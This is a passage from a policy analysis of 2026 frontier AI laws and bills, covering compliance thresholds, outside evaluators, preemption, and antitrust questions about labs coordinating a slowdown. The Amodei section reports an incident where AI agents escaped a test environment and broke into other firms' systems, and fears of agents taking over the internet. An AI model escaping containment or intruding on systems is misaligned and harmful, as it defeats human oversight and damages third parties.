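The state penalties are small for the companies they target. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, so a $3 million penalty equaled about 34 minutes of revenue. An EU fine of 3% would have come to about $1.4 billion. The EU law has no revenue test, so it can also apply to start-ups. California's drafters paired 10^26 operations with $100 million. If that is a rough guide to price, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, which many start-ups could raise. A company with €50 million in revenue could face a fine of up to €15 million, or 30% of its revenue, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

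### What each measure of size misses

The Massachusetts House amendment includes a sensible way to judge thresholds. Under it, the attorney general would have reviewed them every year and favored simple definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can check.

| Measure | Can a company tell in advance? | Can outsiders check? | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | With difficulty | Developers of efficient but dangerous models |
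| Training cost | Roughly, though chip prices change | With difficulty | The same developers, and more of them as computing gets cheaper |
| Total revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Easily, if the company is listed | Well-funded labs with nothing to sell |
| AI revenue | Yes | Only if the company reports it separately | The same labs, and firms that book AI sales as something else |
| AI research spending | Yes | Sometimes | Small firms that modify another company's model |

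A threshold based on total revenue can also cover the wrong company. In California, a supermarket chain that trained one large model would count as a large developer, while a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product would not. The House amendment's test of "AI revenue or research spending" would have reversed both results.

Training compute was meant to identify dangerous models, but it does so poorly. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

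Under the three state laws, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model. Anthropic remains a large frontier developer if it has trained one model above that threshold, but the main duties apply to each frontier model separately. It could therefore release a leading model below the threshold without the report that SB 53 requires for frontier models. Newsom had worried about small, specialized models, but the threshold also excludes general models from one of the richest developers. The EU's presumption would still cover any that took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission could designate the rest.

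The gap will probably grow, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Suppose each year's methods need a quarter of the computing that last year's did. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take

10^26 / 4^t

operations after *t* years. It would fall below 10^25 in about 20 months, and both the American and the European lines would then miss it.

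Earlier forecasts raised the opposite concern. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26, though far fewer companies would be involved. If Kaplan is right that outsiders have overestimated training compute, forecasts based on such estimates may be too high. But a compute threshold can still catch too many models and miss the important ones, as Carnegie's critics of SB 1047 feared, because a large, inefficient training run counts for more than a small, efficient one.

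None of this shows that small developers have become the main danger. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company with few chips can't run many experiments. A small firm is more likely to produce a dangerous model by modifying a strong one that someone else has published. The state laws fit this case awkwardly. They count the computing used in the original training run as well as in any later changes, so a small company's modified copy of a 10^26 model could itself be a frontier model. It is less clear whether the company would become a frontier developer, because the definition covers only someone who trains a model with that much computing. If it did, it would have to issue a short report with each release and give prompt notice of incidents, which are modest requirements. It would not need a risk framework or an audit unless it also earned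 $500 million.

The harm test therefore supports a hybrid rule. Revenue or research spending can identify the companies able to bear heavy duties, and those duties can cover all their most capable models, regardless of training compute. An inexpensive test for dangerous abilities could then extend these duties to the rare small developer whose model is as strong as the leaders'. The Massachusetts Senate's text partly does this by giving evaluators access to a developer's "most capable frontier models", but it would still exclude models below the compute threshold.

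### What compliance costs, and the cliff at $500 million

The state laws do well on cost. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for the duties the laws share. Transformer reads the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that they don't expect SB 315 to be onerous. The audit is the main new expense. Even if a framework, an audit and the staff for them cost $5 million a year, a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on them, and Anthropic would spend about 0.01%. Large firms still have an advantage, but every company below the threshold avoids most of the burden.

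A threshold also creates a cliff, where one more dollar of sales brings the whole cost at once. Take a company with $495 million in revenue that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. If crossing the line costs $5 million a year, the company gains from growing only if its sales rise by more than

$5 million / 0.20 = $25 million

A company expecting only $10 million in new sales would be better off staying just below the threshold. This could matter to a slow-growing firm that trains a large model as a sideline. An AI company whose sales double every year would pass through the $25 million range above the threshold in less than a month.

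For fast-growing companies, the timetable is a bigger problem than the cost. Illinois gives a newly covered developer 90 days before its audit duty begins, while the Massachusetts Senate would allow 180. Latham & Watkins warns that few audit firms have both the technical skill and the independence the Illinois law demands, and advises companies to line up auditors early. If the largest developers hire the best ones first, a newcomer could struggle to find anyone, and a market that looks open could fail the access test. Representative Daniel Didech, who handled the bill in the House, was less worried, pointing to existing small specialist firms and the large accounting firms, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

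Illinois could also shift costs toward newcomers through its fee. Each large developer pays a "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the law, but the statute doesn't define how to calculate the shares. If five companies split a $2 million bill equally, each pays $400,000, whether its revenue is $600 million or $60 billion. If shares were based on revenue, the smaller company would pay very little. The state can choose the method when it sets up the system.

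### Duties that reach small firms through contracts

An exempt company may still have to follow some of these rules because a large customer or supplier insists on it. Under the GDPR, for example, websites dropped small vendors whose mistakes could cost them money. The new AI laws give large developers similar reasons to make demands of small firms. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, so it may require a start-up that hosts its model to notify it within 24. The Illinois auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls for compliance by the developer, its employees and its contractors, so a small firm that tests models or prepares training data may have to produce records it never kept before.

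Some of these demands improve safety, because a stolen model is just as dangerous if the thief got in through a contractor. But the large developer decides which demands to make, and this creates a risk to competition. It could require an expensive security certificate that one of its own products satisfies, or use an incident clause to inspect the business of a customer that also competes with it. The Illinois text does not limit what a developer may pass on. A regulator could publish a standard set of contract terms that count as sufficient, which would give a start-up grounds to refuse anything more.

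The EU law requires the original developer to give companies that build on its model enough technical detail to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The state laws impose only a weaker version of this duty, through the public report that accompanies each new model. The EU law therefore does more to help small firms get technical information, even though its threshold is more likely to cover them.

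### Delay, control and correction

The state laws pass the delay test easily, because a developer may publish its report on the day it releases the model, without an official's approval. They are less reassuring on control. The frameworks must describe how a company takes account of "industry-consensus best practices", and the companies already in the market shape that consensus. A newcomer with a safer but unusual method would have to explain that method, though not change it.

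The thresholds are the hardest part of these laws to correct. Illinois officials must report on the law every year from 2029 and can recommend updates, and California will review its definitions yearly from 2027, but in both states only the legislature can change the thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU threshold by a faster procedure, which lets it respond to results like Kaplan's but also gives industry lobbyists a single office to persuade. A change to a revenue threshold deserves scrutiny if it raises the threshold just as a new rival reaches it, which would help the rival, or lowers it to cover firms whose models pose little danger, which would help the leaders.

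## Outside evaluation in the federal bills of 2026

Illinois auditors will check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. Three federal proposals from 2026 would give outside evaluators the harder job of judging whether a company's models are safe enough. These evaluators would see unreleased models and trade secrets, and their findings could lead the government to halt a product. Competitors therefore have a stake in who the evaluators are and who pays them.

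Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By early December Trahan had released a revised version, so far without Obernolte as a sponsor. On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had written and privately circulated in Congress. In December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, whose only Republican backer is Maloy.

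| Question | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) | SAFE AI Act (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10^26 operations, with outside safety assessments only for the very largest | Frontier labs (the company's June proposal started at 10^25 operations) | Developers of frontier models |
| Who may evaluate? | Organizations that the Commerce Department licenses | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves | Government evaluators inside the companies |
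| Who pays? | The developer hires the evaluator, under funding rules that Commerce writes | The developer may pay, if the amount doesn't depend on the result | The government employs the evaluators |
| Who sets standards? | Commerce sets minimum requirements, and evaluators propose methods | Nobody in government | The government |
| Who can block a model, and when? | The Commerce Secretary, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
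| What happens to state laws? | It overrides state laws on frontier safety | It overrides them, and also stops states from suspending models | Stronger state laws survive |

The December version of the FRONTIER Act keeps the private evaluators and the power to block models, according to Hashim and colleagues. It also leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

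### Licensed evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each release and report serious incidents. A developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Only these companies must also hire a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization.

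To get a license, an evaluator gives Commerce a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how its methods will keep up with the technology. Commerce must find that the plan is adequate and that the evaluator is independent of the AI industry. The evaluator then reports at least every six months on whether the company has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The company has 14 days to describe its fixes, and the evaluator has seven more to judge them. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of getting it.

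An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The company can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

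The bill passes much of the harm test, because it defines a catastrophe and puts the heaviest duties on the companies with the most resources. But Commerce could only raise the thresholds. By Jared Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the 10^26 threshold. The bill's evaluators would have had no duty to assess those models, and Commerce could not have extended the duty to them. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the developer does the first weighing of benefits against risks and has a strong incentive to release.

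The July bill does well on delay. Developers can release a model without an evaluator's approval, and competitors can't use the six-month cycle to hold up a release.

### What Anthropic's draft would do

Anthropic's spokesperson said the leaked draft turned a policy framework the company had published in June into legal language. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework called for mandatory independent evaluation of models trained with more than 10^25 operations and for government power to block dangerous ones.

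Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and violent crimes or thefts that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

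Evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically examine a lab and its models. The lab could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and only a judge of the federal district court in Washington could order the suspension, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model.

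Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case in court, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim does say the draft handles company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automating AI research better than the FRONTIER Act.

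### A rule that binds its author lightly

The critics mostly accused Anthropic of writing a weak bill, and few accused it of trying to keep out rivals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he was "viscerally angry" and argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, wanted a federal regime that could at least evolve if it was going to replace state laws.

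In July, Bullock had called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", and Calvin and Purser had also welcomed it, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill also relies on private evaluators, so the critics were not objecting to private evaluation itself.

Salop and Scheffman showed how a firm can profit from a rule that costs its rivals more than itself. A firm can also profit from a rule that costs every firm little, if it replaces stricter ones. Anthropic's draft would have spared every leading lab the state audits, and a lab could have hired a lenient evaluator and still described its models as independently evaluated. Carpenter and Moss would call a successful effort like this "corrosive" capture. The leaked draft is good evidence of what Anthropic asked for, but Congress has not moved policy toward it.

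Anthropic's other positions fit this explanation poorly. It endorsed the Illinois law and supports the stricter Massachusetts bill, although its own federal draft would have overridden the first and probably the second. A company that only wanted the lightest possible rules would have had little reason to support either state measure.

The sharpest disagreement was over the power to stop a model. Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reported that Anthropic had pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek court orders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, concluded that Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government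 could enforce rules against everyone.

### The case for requiring a judge

Anthropic had reason to fear this, because export controls had taken its two best models off the market in June. Trahan described the administration's approach as "No law. No process. No oversight," according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). After that experience, Anthropic could sincerely want a neutral judge to decide before the government acts, even if it also wants to protect its sales.

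Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, made that argument after the leak. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed a safeguard against abuse, but the bar for using it could not be so high that the government never did. He compared the process to the emergency powers in laws on workplace safety and dangerous chemicals.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that under workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has been notified. He thought the government needed to be able to act at least that fast on frontier models, because some of their harms would be permanent. He added that an evaluator chosen by the lab might be the government's only source of information from inside it. If that evaluator is lenient, Commerce will have little evidence to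 bring to court, and the judge will have no reason to make up for what is missing.

Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls. That is hard to reconcile with its clause barring every other agency from suspending a model, since the June export controls did so in practice. If export controls survive, the draft would not protect Anthropic from another suspension like the one in June. If they don't, the government would lose the only tool it has used to force a model off the market and be left with a slower one.

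The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. Its emergency order would be the only way for a federal agency to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an agency might still restrict one on other grounds. Otherwise the bill is a reasonable compromise between Anthropic and its critics. The Secretary could act first but would have to give written reasons and defend the order soon afterward.

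A smaller lab may need a court's protection even more than Anthropic did. A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days. The hypothetical trailing company in the 30-day example spends $100 million a month and has no other model to sell. A wrongful suspension of that length would use up $450 million of its $600 million. The emergency orders apply to every developer above 10^26 operations, including those too small to need a licensed evaluator, so the speed of the hearing could decide whether such a company survives.

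The draft's instructions to the judge are easier to fix. Calvin noted that the judge must weigh the harm of blocking a model but is not told to weigh the harm of leaving it in use. The draft could require the judge to weigh both and still protect developers from an arbitrary order.

Cimino accepted some of the criticism. He said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk threshold, which Anthropic had taken from California law. He also said the draft left out newer ideas, including those in Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, because the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

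### What an evaluator loses by being strict

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act's rules for its yearly audit both forbid payments that depend on the result. This stops a lab from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different evaluator the next year.

Suppose an evaluator expects to earn a profit of *V* from keeping a client, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by *d*. The harsh report then costs the evaluator d × V. If the evaluator hides the problem, it risks losing its license, and with it the profit from all of its *n* clients. With *q* as the chance that Commerce finds out and revokes the license, hiding the problem stops paying once

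q × n × V > d × V, or q > d / n

If *d* is 30% and the evaluator has five clients of equal value, a 6% chance of losing the license is enough to keep it honest. With only one client, the chance has to exceed 30%.

In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for focusing on a "handful of companies". That focus protects start-ups, but it might well leave each licensed evaluator with only one or two clients to rely on. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have no license to lose and little but their reputations to keep them strict.

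Under the July bill, evaluators face a fairly serious threat of losing their licenses. Commerce must revoke an evaluator's license if models the evaluator approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the company failed to make. This gives evaluators a reason to issue warnings, including unnecessary ones, since a long list of recommended fixes protects them if something goes wrong.

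Lawsuits would add almost no pressure on licensed evaluators, because the bill protects them from nearly all claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to show willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection would help small evaluators compete, since they could hardly buy insurance against a billion-dollar disaster. Andrew Freedman, whose group Fathom supports the bill, praised the prospect of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the immunity would leave Commerce to do nearly all the work of holding them accountable.

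The control test also applies to licensing evaluators, because the evaluators themselves become an industry with incumbents. The bill provides for expert panels to advise Commerce on granting and revoking licenses, but sets no rules for who may sit on them. If established evaluators filled the seats, they could judge their would-be competitors, much as North Carolina's dentists did. The panels would only advise, which is an important safeguard, and the GAO, Congress's auditor, would report every year on barriers to entry and on the evaluators' independence.

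The SAFE AI Act avoids client loyalty by putting government evaluators inside the companies, where they would test models before both internal and public use. It would also give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, far more influence over the industry. A White House that distrusted one company could send it stricter evaluators. CAISI would also need enough staff to test every covered model on time. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary's power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

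One provision of the draft would let CAISI limit how fast developers' models grow in capability, which could protect the leaders even if CAISI were entirely fair. If every company had the same limit, a lab with half the leader's capabilities would still have half of them years later, because catching up requires growing faster than the leader. CAISI could avoid this by applying the limit only to capabilities beyond those already on the market, or by limiting the computing power used in development, which the draft also allows.

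### The smaller lab's cost and access

A hypothetical lab that earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years would fall in the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier. If the yearly audit and its preparation cost $3 million, they would take up 15% of the lab's average annual revenue ($20 million) but only 0.75% of its average annual AI spending ($400 million). The second figure is a better guide to whether the lab can afford the audit, because investors are paying most of its bills.

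The same lab would owe much less under the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, whose heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of $50 million in spending over three years is about $17 million a year, or one-thirtieth of that amount. This threshold exempts ordinary start-ups, but a well-funded challenger would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor much earlier than under the state laws. The leaders would also have to pay for new assessments every six months, so the bill doesn't clearly favor them overall.

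Finding an evaluator could be a bigger obstacle than paying for one. A company that grows into the top tier after the system is running has 90 days to hire a licensed evaluator, and the July text doesn't require any evaluator to accept it as a client. The leading companies will have hired theirs earlier. The White House's AI task force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, which could tie up the few qualified firms before Congress passes a bill. Commerce could reduce the problem by extending the 90 days for any company that shows every licensed evaluator turned it down.

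A newcomer might also worry about hiring an evaluator that works for its strongest competitor. The July bill allows security and confidentiality rules that are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets. The evaluator must describe in its report any limit on its access, so a lab could protect its secrets without quietly hiding a problem.

Anthropic's draft is the easiest on smaller labs. Self-certified evaluators would be plentiful and probably cheap, and nobody could keep a new one out of the market. But an unknown lab has more to gain from a credible evaluation than a famous one. Carpenter's model explains why a regulator is slower to trust a company it doesn't know, and a respected evaluator's report could partly make up for the company's lack of a track record. If anyone can register as an evaluator, that report is worth little, and customers may choose companies they already trust.

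### Preemption

In June, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's critics thought its October draft bill fell well short of that standard. Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite it. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

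The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause would have overridden the state laws immediately, while ARI expected the federal evaluators to take years to set up. The duty to hire one would begin, at the earliest, a year after Commerce licensed the first evaluator able to take a client. Illinois's audit requirement could have disappeared before anything replaced it, although the bill's own yearly compliance audit, which needs no licensed evaluator, would have started a year after enactment. AVERI suggested keeping each state law until its federal replacement is ready.

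The clause also had no expiration date, whereas the sponsors' earlier discussion draft had proposed a broader preemption lasting three years. The clause therefore did badly on the correction test. If the federal rules proved too weak, states could not have tried anything stronger, and lawmakers could not have compared states to help judge whether a milder rule works.

Preemption does little for small labs because the state laws already exempt them from the expensive duties. Most of the savings from a single national rule would go to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Those savings could be real, because three states with different reporting deadlines and audit rules mean three sets of paperwork. But a federal law could remove that duplication by letting one audit report satisfy every state, while still allowing states to ask for more.

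In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act take the same approach. Cimino warned that some members of Congress would be reluctant to vote for a law that put no limit on state or federal regulation. If he is right, sponsors may have to accept some preemption to win votes, and AVERI's condition would make that much less risky.

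## Industry-run standards and antitrust exemptions for AI labs

The evaluators in the federal bills would answer, at least on paper, to the Commerce Department. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that the AI labs instead fund their own regulator, under government supervision. A related proposal would exempt the labs from parts of antitrust law so they could cooperate on safety, and even agree to slow down. Both proposals would let competitors make safety decisions together, which is how rivals shut out Hydrolevel's fuel cutoff and Indian Head's plastic conduit.

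### A regulator that the labs would fund

Hassabis published his plan on July 14, 2026, and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) says labs would at first share their models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body would also write the tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the labs would fund it, and that it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. The same organization would therefore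 write the tests, judge the results and rely on funding from the companies it judged.

Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of Block and Box among the plan's supporters. Block and Box mostly buy AI rather than compete to build the strongest models, so they would lose if the body shut out cheaper suppliers. Their support is mild evidence that the plan isn't a scheme to exclude rivals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the day it opened. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

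### What FINRA's record suggests

FINRA was formed in 2007, when two older self-regulators merged. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and spends over $1 billion a year. It raises this money from the industry, mostly through fees, and keeps the fines it collects.

FINRA's formal safeguards are good. The SEC can reject its rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. An official with no stake in the market can therefore overrule the industry, as the Supreme Court required of North Carolina's dental board. Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, and small firms have reserved seats.

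FINRA's enforcement record is weaker. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, owned a member firm and had helped govern FINRA's predecessor. FINRA's defenders reply that it had no authority to examine the investment-advice business he used for the fraud, and that the SEC missed the fraud too. The law professor Andrew Tuch found that FINRA had seldom disciplined investment bankers, which could mean that the bankers behaved well or that FINRA wasn't looking. Defenders also say that people who know the business make better examiners, and that taxpayers would otherwise have to pay for the examiners.

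The comparison with FINRA is weakest on the number of members. FINRA has thousands, and hardly any could damage it by leaving. An AI body might have six. If they split the budget equally, each would provide about 17%, and as long as membership was voluntary, a lab that disliked its results could threaten to withdraw that money. Equal shares would also be hard on newcomers, as with the Illinois fee, but if the body charged by revenue instead, the largest lab might provide most of its regulator's budget.

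If a government agency set compulsory fees, labs could no longer threaten to leave. The body would also need an appeals process fast enough for a lab with only one product to survive the wait. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Likewise, a government agency should have a chance to review a bad test result before it keeps a model off the market, unless releasing the model immediately could do permanent harm.

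### Influence without a majority

The labs could steer such a body without controlling its board. Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts about regulatory capture in AI policy, including how companies were influencing the process. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means deciding what problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine the control of information. Seven mentioned officials' deference to people of high status, and seven mentioned the media.

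These numbers count the experts who brought up each channel and don't measure how well it works. They still suggest a weakness in an industry-funded body, because agenda-setting and control of information matter most in choosing the tests. A lab knows which dangers its models handle well. If it proposes tests for those dangers and keeps quiet about others, the board may approve a slanted set of tests in good faith. Wei and colleagues recommended technical expertise inside government and independent research funding, which would give a supervisor some way to notice the slant.

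The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed several private regulators instead of one. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Each company must buy oversight from one of them but can choose which. This makes unfair treatment easier to correct than under a single body, since a newcomer that one regulator treats unfairly can go to another. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators resemble this scheme.

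Labs could still shop for a lenient regulator, as they could with the evaluators in the federal bills. The government is supposed to revoke the licenses of regulators that get bad results, but with rare disasters it may not see any results for years. Suppose a careful regulator keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at each of its five clients to 1%, while a careless one lets it rise to 2%. Over five years, the chance of no disaster at all is

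0.99^25 ≈ 78% for the careful regulator, and 0.98^25 ≈ 60% for the careless one.

The careless regulator would probably have a perfect record, so the government would have to judge regulators by near misses and its own spot checks of models. It would need its own experts to do that.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

An industry body that could coordinate a slowdown would raise a further legal problem. Amodei (2026) made the fullest case for such a body in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. He argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer. He also cited an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

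Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab gives outside evaluators such as METR employee-like access. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step is "legally challenging" and would need government support. On September 21, OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

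Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the safety case for coordination in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each does better by not holding back. For example, two hypothetical labs of equal size might each spend $500 million a quarter on new models just to keep up with the other. If only one lab halves its spending, it saves $250 million but loses $600 million in sales, so neither does it. If both halve their spending, each saves $250 million and neither loses customers.

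The labs would profit from an agreement to slow down whether or not their models are dangerous. If the models are dangerous, the agreement also protects the public, but otherwise customers just wait longer for better products. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is a sensible way to persuade competitors but also describes what members of a cartel want. Requiring labs to spend the money they save by slowing down on safety research would make such an agreement much less attractive as a cartel.

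### Who called it a cartel

The sharpest attack came from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." The column's author, Erick Erickson, says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it. Sacks also denied that METR was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". It is unclear how far he spoke for the government. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes him as a former official, while the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* calls him a top Trump adviser on AI.

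On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Reuters). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

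Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. That gives it a motive to protect its lead, but a slowdown that bound only the leaders would help the labs behind them catch up. Entrants are in danger when the leaders persuade a government to bind everyone, or when they control something that other labs need.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief said the company had been working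 with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. These statements show that the labs were talking, but not that any had delayed a model. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

### What labs can already do together

The risk to competition depends on what the labs agree about.

| Agreement | Danger to competition | Treatment under existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of attacks and model failures | Low, unless the reports reveal prices or launch plans | Usually lawful, and a separate exemption covers cyber threats |
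| Use common safety tests | Moderate, because a test can favor the models of those who wrote it | Usually lawful if the procedures are fair |
| Delay releases or training | High, because customers wait while the labs save money | A court might condemn it without weighing its benefits |
| Decide who may enter the market or use a shared resource | Highest | Often illegal outright if the group controls something rivals need |

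Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits as they would for a product standard. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The labs' main argument, that racing makes AI unsafe, resembles one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978, when it struck down a rule that kept professional engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers said that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, because only Congress can decide that.

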